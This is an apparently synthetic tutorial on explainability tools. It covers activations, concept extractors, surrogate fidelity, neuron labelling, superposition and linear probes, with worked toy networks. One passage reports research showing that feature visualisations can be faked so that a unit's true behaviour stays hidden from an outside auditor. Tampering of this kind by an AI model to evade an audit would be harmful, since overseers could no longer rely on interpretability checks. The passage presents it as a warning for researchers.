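# Concepts, activations and surrogate models in explainability tools

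## What are concepts, activations and surrogate models?

Explainability tools are methods for finding out why a machine-learning model produces its outputs. The model may be a classifier that labels photographs, a system that computes scores from tabular data such as age, income and blood pressure, or a language model that continues a text. Engineers choose how to train the model, but the training process sets its thousands to billions of internal numbers. Inputs and outputs alone rarely show why a model rejected a particular loan application or flagged a particular scan as suspicious.

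Most of these tools use some mix of activations, concepts and surrogate models. Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes on the way from input to output. Concepts are properties that a person would recognise, such as stripes in a picture or negation in a sentence, and researchers look for traces of them in the activations. Surrogate models are simpler models, such as a short formula or a small decision tree, that researchers fit to stand in for all or part of the original model.

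Research on concepts, activations and surrogate models goes back decades. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, goes back to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues discussed how a network can spread a concept over several units. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus found that the early layers of an image classifier detected edges, while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Researchers then spent several years training small classifiers on activations to see which grammatical properties they could recover. By mid-2024 automated methods could extract recurring patterns from models with billions of parameters. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists work from 1995 among the studies that compare a surrogate's outputs with those of the original model.

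### Neurons, layers and activations

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, by loose analogy with the brain. Each neuron receives some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant) and passes the total through a fixed non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. A very common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer serve as the inputs of the next. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations depend on the input.

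A layer's activations form a vector, and all the vectors the layer can produce make up its activation space. In image classifiers, a unit is often a filter, which gives an activation for each position in the picture. A language model computes a vector for every word or word fragment. A single prediction can take millions of multiplications, according to the chapter *Methods Overview* in Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, so nobody can follow the whole calculation by hand.

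Tools usually split the network at one layer and examine the activations there. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) write the model as f = g∘h, or f(x) = g(h(x)), where h maps an input x to the activations of the chosen layer and g maps those activations to the output. The researcher chooses the layer. A property that is easy to find in a late layer may be hard to find in an early one, so a claim about "the network" is nearly always a claim about one choice of h.

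A network small enough to check on paper makes this concrete. It is invented for illustration, and it has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two neurons:

a1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

a2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

output = a1 + a2

Here h turns (x1, x2) into the activation vector (a1, a2), and g adds the two entries. For the input (2, 1), the activations are (3, 1) and the output is 4. The table shows that input and three others, with 2·x1 for comparison.

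| Input (x1, x2) | Activations (a1, a2) | Output | 2·x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (3, 1) | 4 | 4 |
| (3, 0) | (3, 3) | 6 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 3) | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 |

The first three rows agree because x1 is at least as large as the absolute value of x2 (x1 ≥ |x2|). Whenever this holds, neither neuron receives a negative total, so the ReLUs change nothing. The output is then (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2), which equals 2·x1 because x2 cancels. In the last row, the second neuron receives −3 and outputs zero, so x2 no longer cancels.

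### Concepts as functions, and where they lie

Many older explanation methods work with a model's input features, the variables it receives, and highlight the pixels or words that contributed most to a prediction. A highlighted patch of pixels marks a place in the picture but doesn't show which property of that place mattered, such as its colour, its texture, or the object it belongs to. In *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) give this limitation as a main reason for explaining models through concepts instead.

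They also found that the literature uses "concept" for different things, which they sort into four types and illustrate with a bird classifier. A symbolic concept is an attribute that people define beforehand, such as having a beak. An unsupervised concept is a cluster of similar examples, such as green birds, which someone has to inspect before naming. A prototype is a training example or part of one, such as the hooked beak of a particular parrot. A textual concept comes from a written description of the class.

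Kůr and colleagues cover these cases with a single definition. A concept is a function c that assigns every input a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means the property is absent, 1 means it is present, and values in between indicate degrees. The function is defined on inputs, not on the network, so "striped" has a value for every photograph whether or not any model responds to stripes. The definition also admits functions that no person would care about, such as one that equals 1 whenever the ninetieth pixel has an even value. It doesn't determine whether a concept is meaningful to people, which Kůr and colleagues leave to separate evaluation.

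An extractor links concepts to activations. It is a function e that takes the activations of a layer and returns a number between 0 and 1. If e(h(x)) is close to c(x) across the inputs of interest, researchers can read the concept from that layer. In the toy network, a suitable extractor for the concept "x1 is greater than 1" adds the two activations and returns 1 if the total exceeds 2, and 0 otherwise. At (2, 1) the total is 4, and the extractor correctly returns 1. It is right for every input with x1 ≥ |x2|. But at (0, 3) the total is 3, so the extractor still returns 1 although x1 is zero. A researcher who tested it only on inputs with x1 ≥ |x2| would have missed this error.

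Neither neuron's activation determines x1 on its own. The first, for example, outputs 3 at both (2, 1) and (3, 0). Within the region, the sum of the two activations does determine x1. Taking this sum is the same as projecting the activation vector onto the direction (1, 1), which means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. At (2, 1), this gives 3·1 + 1·1 = 4. The size of x1 is therefore represented along a direction in activation space rather than by a single neuron. Much current work assumes that large networks often represent concepts this way. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives one reason for the move away from single neurons, which is that one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

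The same paper explains the word "feature", which confuses many newcomers because its meaning varies between fields. In research on network internals, a feature may be a neuron, a direction, an element that an auxiliary network has learned from the activations, or a node in a diagram of the computation. In statistics, it is a variable that goes into the model. The longer names "input feature" (a pixel, a word, a column) and "learned feature" (a pattern that an auxiliary network finds in activations) distinguish the two uses.

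### Surrogate models and fidelity

Engineers have long used surrogate models as fast approximations of slow simulations, such as those of airflow around a wing. In explainability, people use a surrogate because it is readable, and its speed hardly matters. For the toy network, the formula s(x) = 2·x1 is a surrogate. It has one term, while the network has two neurons, and a reader can see from it that, inside the region, raising x1 by 1 raises the output by 2 and changing x2 has no effect.

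To fit a surrogate, a researcher chooses a family of simple models and searches it for a good compromise between accuracy and simplicity. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) states the aim as a sum to minimise, which in words is

misfit between s and f on a set of inputs U + λ × complexity of s.

The complexity term might be the number of terms in a formula, rules in a list or levels in a decision tree. The number λ sets how much accuracy the researcher will give up for a shorter explanation. Its right value depends on who has to read the result, so it cannot be derived from a theorem.

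Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match those of the model it stands for. A common measure is R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate's outputs account for. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) explains that 1 is a perfect match and a negative value means that the surrogate does worse than a constant guess. The toy network shows that R² can depend heavily on the choice of U. On the first three inputs in the table, the formula 2·x1 has an R² of exactly 1. With the fourth input included, its squared errors add up to 9, while those of the best constant guess (3.75, the mean output) add up to 8.75, so R² drops to about −0.03 even though neither the network nor the formula has changed. A fidelity score is therefore close to meaningless without a description of the inputs used to calculate it.

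A second limit is that fidelity measures agreement with the model, not with the world the model is supposed to describe, so a faithful surrogate may still be a poor guide to that world. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict numerical quantities. Some surrogates matched their network closely but predicted the real data worse than a linear model trained directly on those data.

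### Local and global, post-hoc and built-in

A local explanation concerns one input, such as a single rejected application. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across a whole dataset or domain. Local and global surrogates differ in U. Around (2, 1) the toy network equals 2·x1. Around (0, 3), x2 is larger than x1, so the second neuron outputs zero and the network equals x1 + x2. Each formula is an exact local surrogate near its point, but only the second depends on x2. A single linear formula for the entire plane would have to average the two and would be wrong almost everywhere. *Context-Adaptive Inference* warns that a global surrogate can smooth away distinct regimes in this way, and recommends that researchers report how they drew the neighbourhood of a local surrogate and for what fraction of test cases the local fit was acceptable.

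The other distinction is between post-hoc and built-in explanations. Post-hoc methods explain a finished model without changing it. Built-in explanations come from a model designed to be readable, such as a short decision tree or a linear regression with few terms. The distinction is less obvious for concept-based explanations, because the built-in ones still use deep networks. As Poeta and colleagues describe it, the designer requires one intermediate layer to represent chosen concepts, such as beak shape and wing colour, and the later layers base the prediction on that layer. A post-hoc method would instead search the layers of an existing bird classifier for beak shape.

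*Methods Overview* treats such categories loosely. Logistic regression is usually considered readable by design, but most people can make sense of its coefficients only after a further calculation that closely resembles a post-hoc method. The distinction does determine what access an explainer needs. Fitting a surrogate to a model's outputs requires only being able to run the model on chosen inputs, so it works for any kind of model, including one that belongs to another company. Methods that use activations require access to the network's internals.

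### How tools combine the parts

Three examples show how explainability tools usually combine concepts, activations and surrogate models. To test a named concept such as "striped", a researcher collects a model's activations for striped images and for other images, finds the direction that best separates them (a concept activation vector), and checks whether shifting activations along it raises the score for "zebra". To discover unnamed concepts, a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, and then inspects the inputs that activate each direction. To explain a single decision without looking inside the model, LIME varies the input, records the outputs and fits a linear model (the surrogate) to them, giving most weight to the variants closest to the original.

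Even when a method for discovering concepts works as planned, it can be unclear whether the concepts belong to the model or to the method. For example, the activation vector (3, 1) can be written as 3·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1), with one term per neuron, or as 2·(1, 1) + 1·(1, −1), with one term per input (x1 = 2 and x2 = 1). Both sums equal the vector exactly, so the vector alone gives no reason to prefer either. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes the same objection to sparse autoencoders on real networks, arguing that the features they learn are not the only possible decomposition of the activations.

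Named concepts raise a different problem, because a network may carry information that does not affect its output. In the toy network, again with x1 ≥ |x2|, projecting the activations onto (1, −1) gives a1 − a2 = 2·x2. A researcher could recover x2 exactly from this layer and conclude that the network relies on it, even though x2 has no influence on the output in this region. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) relays the warning that a classifier trained on activations may pick up a mere correlation between activation and concept that the network itself does not use.

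A surrogate can match every output of a model while computing it differently. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats all explanations as surrogates and holds that each needs a stated set of questions it should answer correctly. In its account, these include questions about interventions when the claim calls for them. In an intervention, a researcher changes an activation during a run and records the effect. The formula 2·x1 correctly answers every question about inputs and outputs when x1 ≥ |x2|. But if a researcher sets the second neuron to zero at the input (2, 1), the network's output falls from 4 to 3, and the formula can't predict this because it has no second neuron to set to zero.

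## What does a single neuron's activation tell us?

We can learn little about an input from a single activation, because very different inputs can produce the same number, as in the toy network. An activation becomes informative only when compared with the same neuron's activations for other inputs. Researchers therefore use several methods to try to describe which inputs give a neuron high activations and which don't.

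### Collecting the strongest inputs

The simplest way to interpret a neuron is to run the network on a dataset, sort the inputs by the neuron's activation and look at the top ten or so. If these top-activating examples share a property, the researcher takes that property as the neuron's meaning. For an image filter, the researcher looks at the patches of each picture where the activation was highest.

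The top of the list depends on the dataset. If every input has x2 = 0 and a positive x1, the first toy neuron outputs exactly x1, so it appears to measure x1. If every input has x1 = 0 and a positive x2, the same neuron outputs x2. Two researchers who each had one of these datasets would interpret the neuron differently, and neither would discover that it adds the two inputs.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this problem in BERT, a 2018 language model whose last layer represents a sentence as 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and fed the model 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions on the website Quora, two samples of Wikipedia and a collection of novels. Among the Quora questions, neuron 221 activated most strongly for those about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences in one Wikipedia sample described dated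 historical events, and its top sentences in the novels described people taking things out of pockets and cases.

To find out how common this was, they collected the top ten sentences for 25 randomly chosen neurons. As controls, they added the top ten for 33 random directions in activation space and 29 sets of ten random sentences. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-activating or random. Both found one in 80% of the neurons' sets, 82% of the random directions' sets and 14% of the random sets. Across the four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. The result for random directions is more damaging, because it means a convincing set of top examples is no evidence that a neuron is a special unit of meaning.

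Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the layout of the activation space. Each dataset's sentences occupy their own region, and similar sentences lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours and resemble one another. Some neurons did track something stable. The researchers checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This held for 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four datasets, which is still far more than chance would give. They advise testing every interpretation on several datasets. Newer tools have since had a similar problem with random directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work on sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values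 but which still scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

### Synthesising an input

Activation maximisation, which Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009, generates an image that strongly activates a neuron instead of searching a dataset for one. A program starts from random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, and adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise it. It repeats the last two steps many times. Extra terms in the calculation keep the image smooth enough for a person to interpret. Researchers call the result a feature visualisation.

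Suppose both inputs to the toy network must lie between 0 and 3. Raising either one raises the first neuron's activation by the same amount, so the procedure reaches (3, 3), where the activation is 6. This correctly shows that both inputs matter, but not whether one alone is enough to activate the neuron. A unit that computes 2·min(x1, x2) would also reach its maximum of 6 at (3, 3), but at (3, 0) it would output 0, while the toy neuron would output 3.

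Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, proved a general limit on predicting a unit's activations from its extremes. Suppose a researcher knows a unit's highest and lowest activations and the inputs that produce them. For a new input, no method can guarantee a better prediction than the midpoint between the two values, or even guarantee to tell which of them the new activation will be closer to. Knowing that the activation is a piecewise linear function of the input, as it is in ReLU networks, doesn't help. Such guarantees exist only for very simple functions, such as a straight line in a single variable.

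That is a worst-case result and may not hold for real units, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary image classifier, Inception-V1. Each unit in its last layer stands for a known class, so a good synthesised image of a cat should produce activations in the earlier layers similar to those produced by photographs of cats. They scored this similarity on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is that between photographs of different classes. The synthesised images scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and the similarity rose only in the last third. The synthesised cat therefore activates the cat unit strongly, but through largely different intermediate activations from those a photograph produces. The test covers only one network and one way of making the images, so other combinations may do better.

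Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can fake its visualisations. They added a small circuit that detects whether an input is a photograph or a synthesised image and switches the unit's behaviour accordingly. One altered unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a donut. Altering every unit in the last layer this way reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. An outside auditor who relied on visualisations could therefore be deceived. The researchers recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses about a unit, not to confirm them, and always alongside examples from a dataset.

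### Matching activations to labelled regions

A person has to name what top examples and synthesised images show. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated this naming with a large set of images whose objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours were already labelled, mostly pixel by pixel.

Their method first records a unit's activation map for every picture, that is, its activation at every position. It then sets a threshold T so that only 0.5% of all these activations, over all pictures and positions, exceed it. Next it enlarges each map to the size of its picture and marks the pixels where the activation reaches T. This gives a mask M, which the method compares with the labelled region L of each concept:

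IoU = (pixels in both M and L) / (pixels in M or L or both), with both counts added up over the pictures.

IoU stands for intersection over union. Suppose a unit's masks cover 100 pixels, lamps cover 60, and the two share 20. The union is 100 + 60 − 20 = 140 pixels, so the IoU is 20/140, or about 0.14. Suppose ceilings cover 1,000 pixels and share 40 with the masks. The masks overlap more with ceilings than with lamps, but they miss most of the ceiling pixels, so the IoU is only 40/1,060, or about 0.038. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04, so this unit would count as a detector for lamps but not ceilings. The cut-off is lenient, since seven shared pixels would have been enough for "lamp". They report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

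Human raters then judged the labels for an early image classifier, AlexNet. For the units that people could interpret in its last convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because the available colour and texture labels suited only a minority of the units. A unit that responds to something outside the list of labels can't get a good score.

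Bau and colleagues also compared single neurons with random directions. They randomly rotated the activation space of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new axis was a mixture of all 256 units. The rotation lost no information, because the next layer could undo it, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. In this layer, single neurons therefore matched concepts much better than random directions did, the opposite of what Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT.

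A distinction in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) would explain the difference. A function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which encourages properties to line up with individual neurons during training. Elhage and colleagues say a layer with such a function has a privileged basis. The AlexNet layer has one, whereas the numbers from BERT are closer to a running total of the outputs from every part of the network, and the axes of such a total are more or less arbitrary.

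### Describing neurons in words

A language model can describe a neuron without a fixed list of concepts. In a procedure Bills and colleagues published in 2023, a language model reads passages of text along with the neuron's activations and writes a short description. A language model then predicts the neuron's activations on a set of passages, given only the description. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

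Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) showed in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that 19 existing methods for scoring neuron descriptions fit one scheme. Each method compares two lists of numbers for the same inputs: the neuron's activations and how well the description applies to each input. The second list may come from human raters, a labelled dataset or a model. The methods also need a metric, the formula that compares the lists, and Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 of them.

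One introductory example is a neuron that is active for pets, with a dataset of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of strongly activating inputs that fit the neuron's description, and precision is the share of inputs fitting the description that strongly activate the neuron.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
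| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", and precision does the same for "dog" and "cat". Only IoU scores "pet", the correct concept, above the other three.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned these failures into two sanity checks. Both start from a correct description and the inputs marked as fitting it. One check randomly unmarks half of those inputs, which makes the description too specific. The other randomly marks extra inputs until the number marked has doubled, which makes it too general. A metric passes if its score drops noticeably in both checks for more than 90% of neurons, on real neurons and on idealised ones. The table gives the results on real neurons for some of the metrics. Its last column, from a separate experiment on neurons whose concept is known, shows how reliably each metric ranks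 correct descriptions above wrong ones, where 1 is the best possible value.

| Metric | Score drops when labels are deleted | Score drops when labels are added | Ranking of known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Correlation, half the sample from the strongest activations | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |

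The five metrics that passed were correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (an average of precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most of the failures have to do with rarity. Suppose a neuron is active for 10 inputs out of 10,000 and its description fits exactly those 10. If we loosen the description to fit 10 more, accuracy drops only from 1 to 0.999, because the description still matches the neuron's activity on the other 9,980 inputs, while IoU drops from 1 to 0.5. Passing is a minimum requirement, and a metric that passes can still have weaknesses. For example, cosine similarity is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

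These results cast doubt on much earlier work. Showing people the top examples and asking whether a description fits them measures recall, so raters would have accepted "animal" for the pet neuron. The human ratings in *Network Dissection* were roughly of this kind, although its IoU score passes both checks. Bills and colleagues used correlation, but it fails when half of the sample is drawn from the strongest activations, as theirs was.

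A description can fit a neuron's strongest activations and still be wrong about the rest of the range. Many inputs that fit the description may leave the neuron inactive, as bears and monkeys do in the example. The neuron may also respond more weakly to something else. If a neuron outputs about 9 for cat faces and about 4 for the fronts of cars, its top ten examples will all be cat faces in any dataset with enough of them. The description "cat faces" fits all ten but omits the neuron's response to cars.

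### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated properties, such as cat faces and cars. According to Elhage and colleagues, image classifiers contain a fair number of neurons with one clear meaning, but such neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network represents more properties of its inputs than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions in activation space. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store far more than n properties if their directions overlap slightly. Because of this overlap, reading off one property also picks up a little of the others, which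 is called interference.

Shi and colleagues give an example with three properties, A, B and C, and two neurons whose outputs can be negative. Each property has a direction, 120 degrees from the other two: (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. When a property is present, the network adds its direction to the activations. To read a property, one projects the activations onto its direction and applies a ReLU.

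| Present | Activations | Projections onto A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is present, the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it. When A and B are present, the readings for A and B are each half their correct value. When all three properties are present, they cancel out, and no method of reading could distinguish this input from one with none of them. The first neuron is polysemantic because all three properties change its activation.

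Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the properties occur together. If each of the three appears independently in 1% of inputs, two or more appear together in only about 0.03% of inputs. A network with one neuron for A, one for B and none for C would be wrong about C in 1% of inputs.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training alone can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress five properties of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover them. When all five properties were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Networks without the final ReLU never stored more properties than they had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues said they were unsure how much of this carries over to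 real networks.

The evidence from real networks is less direct. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, examined the output layers of four families of open language models. These layers have a direction for each word fragment in the vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of directions in at most a few thousand dimensions, so some overlap is unavoidable. They found that the average squared overlap is roughly inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, as their toy model of strong superposition predicts. However, directions chosen at random would follow the same trend. The result also concerns word fragments in the output layer, which are far removed from what neurons in the middle of the network respond to.

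Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence of superposition too, because they can arise without it. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating an arrangement with one feature per neuron is enough to produce them. In the toy network, for example, the activations equal x1·(1, 1) + x2·(1, −1) when x1 ≥ |x2|. Both neurons respond to both inputs, but the two directions are at right angles and don't interfere. Barez and colleagues still regard superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They add that methods for undoing superposition can produce interpretable results even when there is none, so the success of those methods doesn't prove that it exists.

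### From neurons to directions

According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), *Toy Models of Superposition* and frustration with polysemantic neurons set off the effort to break activations down into learned directions, which produced sparse autoencoders. The case for directions doesn't depend on the superposition hypothesis, since a rotation alone also leaves neurons with mixed meanings. It is strongest in layers without a privileged basis, where there is little reason to single out the coordinate axes. A search for directions can in principle still find individual neurons, because each neuron is itself a direction, such as (1, 0) in a layer with two neurons.

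Recent work suggests that researchers dismissed neurons too early. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that lets the language model Llama 3.1 8B match a verb to its subject, as in "the parents are". They replaced the activations of all other units in the studied layers with averages. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve the behaviour almost completely, which is roughly as few units as sparse autoencoders need. Earlier comparisons had measured the outputs of the model's feed-forward blocks, which have no privileged basis. Arora and colleagues instead measured the neurons inside the blocks, right after the non-linear function, and this change alone made the sets about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's influence closed most of the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders.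 However, the main tests use short template sentences, and a small set of neurons can control a behaviour even if the individual neurons don't each have a single meaning.

Many tools still work with directions, because a direction can track a concept that no single neuron tracks. In the toy network, for example, the direction (1, 1) tracks x1 when x1 ≥ |x2|. The drawback is that, unlike neurons, directions have to be found, either by fitting a probe to labelled examples of a concept or by training a sparse autoencoder on unlabelled activations.

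## How is a named concept found in a layer, and does the model use it?

A probe is a small model that predicts from a layer's activations whether a concept is present in the input. To build one, a researcher collects inputs, labels each as containing the concept or not, runs them through the network and records the activations of one layer. The researcher then trains the probe on these activation vectors and their labels, keeping the network's weights fixed.

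Most probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and predicts "present" if the total is positive:

w1·a1 + w2·a2 + … + b > 0

Training adjusts the weights and the constant until the predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. The weights form a vector in activation space, and the sum of the products is the projection of the activations onto that vector. A trained linear probe therefore amounts to a direction and a cut-off. The researcher then checks its accuracy on labelled inputs that were not in the training data.

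In the toy network, projecting the activations onto (1, −1) gives 2·x2 when x1 ≥ |x2|. In that region, a probe with weights (1, −1) and b = 0 is therefore 100% accurate for the concept "x2 is positive". No cut-off on either neuron alone could achieve this accuracy.

Low probe accuracy doesn't prove that a concept is missing from a layer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nanda and colleagues probed a network trained on move records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white were right only 62 to 75% of the time. When the labels distinguished "my" discs from "your" discs, accuracy reached 99%. Both sets of labels describe the same board, but the players alternate, so "mine" means black on one move and white on the next, and a direction that tracks "mine" doesn't consistently track black.

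### Do concepts lie along directions?

Linear probes rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent properties of their inputs as directions in activation space. The strong version covers every property a network uses, and the weak version covers only some. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons to expect networks to represent concepts as directions. Much of a network's calculation is multiplying by weights and adding constants, which can pass on or change a direction with little distortion. Many networks also rescale their activation vectors between layers, which changes a vector's length but largely preserves its direction. Experiments also provide considerable evidence, as researchers have repeatedly found single directions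 that predict sentiment, gender, truthfulness or a model's refusal to answer. Shifting the activations along these directions changes the model's behaviour accordingly.

The strong version also has clear counterexamples. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A linear probe for "Monday" can still work, because a straight line can separate any one point on the circle from the other six. But no single direction tracks the position in the week, because projecting the circle onto a line puts points from opposite sides next to each other. Lee and colleagues also list spirals for numbers in addition problems and concentric layers for a word's position in a sequence. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for current language models.

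The weak version, by contrast, is almost impossible to refute. If a property doesn't lie along a direction, a defender can reply that the claim covers only some properties. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to name the model, the layer, the property and the dataset. An older example shows why the dataset matters. In word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should be close to "queen". With GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, this method solved 75% of such analogies on one test but fewer than 30% on a larger one.

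It is also unclear when directions form. In 2025 work cited by the survey, Merullo and colleagues found that a simple linear rule could turn a model's representation of a country into that of its capital, but could not do the same for a company and its chief executive. The rule tended to work for pairs that often occur together in the training data. The mathematical arguments for linear structure apply to a network's last layer, but experiments usually find it most clearly in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

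A concept that a network stores along a direction may still be hard to read with a linear probe, because under superposition directions overlap and interfere with each other. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats linear storage and linear reading as separate assumptions and proves that non-linear reading can recover more than linear reading. A failed linear probe therefore doesn't rule out that later layers can read the concept with their non-linear functions.

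### How much of the accuracy comes from the probe?

One response would be to use more flexible probes, such as small neural networks. But if the activations preserve all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. A probe for parts of speech might just memorise that "dog" is a noun and "quickly" an adverb, without relying on any representation of grammar in the network.

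Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk with ELMo, a language model from 2018. They first trained probes to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it the same throughout, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

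| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, through a bottleneck of 10 numbers | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units also learns nearly all of the random labels, so its high accuracy on parts of speech reveals little about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units lowers accuracy on the real task by a tenth of a percentage point but makes the result much more informative. Training on fewer sentences and penalising large weights could also raise selectivity, though only within narrow ranges of settings. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was then the most popular way to limit what probes can learn,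 but it didn't reliably help.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

The method assumes that success on the control task is due only to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this. Its probe, which works by prompting the language model, learned the random tags with an accuracy of 74.48%, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, but other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. If the probe had learned the random tags unaided, it should have been able to learn them from any representation. But random tags still depend on which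 word is present, so they are easier to learn from a layer that encodes words clearly. Low selectivity may therefore reflect the layer as well as the probe.

Control tasks also have to preserve the shortcut that a probe could take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an activation vector from a language model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with vectors from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The control therefore shuffles the success labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, so they had picked up more than position. The average margin in the probability of ranking a random success above a random failure was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

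### Encoded and used

A selective probe shows that a layer encodes a concept, but not that the rest of the network uses it. Encoding concerns the path from the input to the activations, while use concerns the path from the activations to the output. Lee and colleagues criticise much of the literature for conflating the two.

In the toy network, the probe for x2 is perfect when x1 ≥ |x2|. To find out whether the output depends on its direction, (1, −1), we can move the activations a small distance ε along it:

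(a1 + ε) + (a2 − ε) = a1 + a2

The output doesn't change, so its derivative along this direction (the rate of change per unit of ε) is 0. Moving the activations along (1, 1) instead gives (a1 + ε) + (a2 + ε) = a1 + a2 + 2ε, so the derivative is 2. The layer encodes both inputs exactly, but the output uses only x1. However accurate the probe is, it can't reveal this, because it doesn't use the output.

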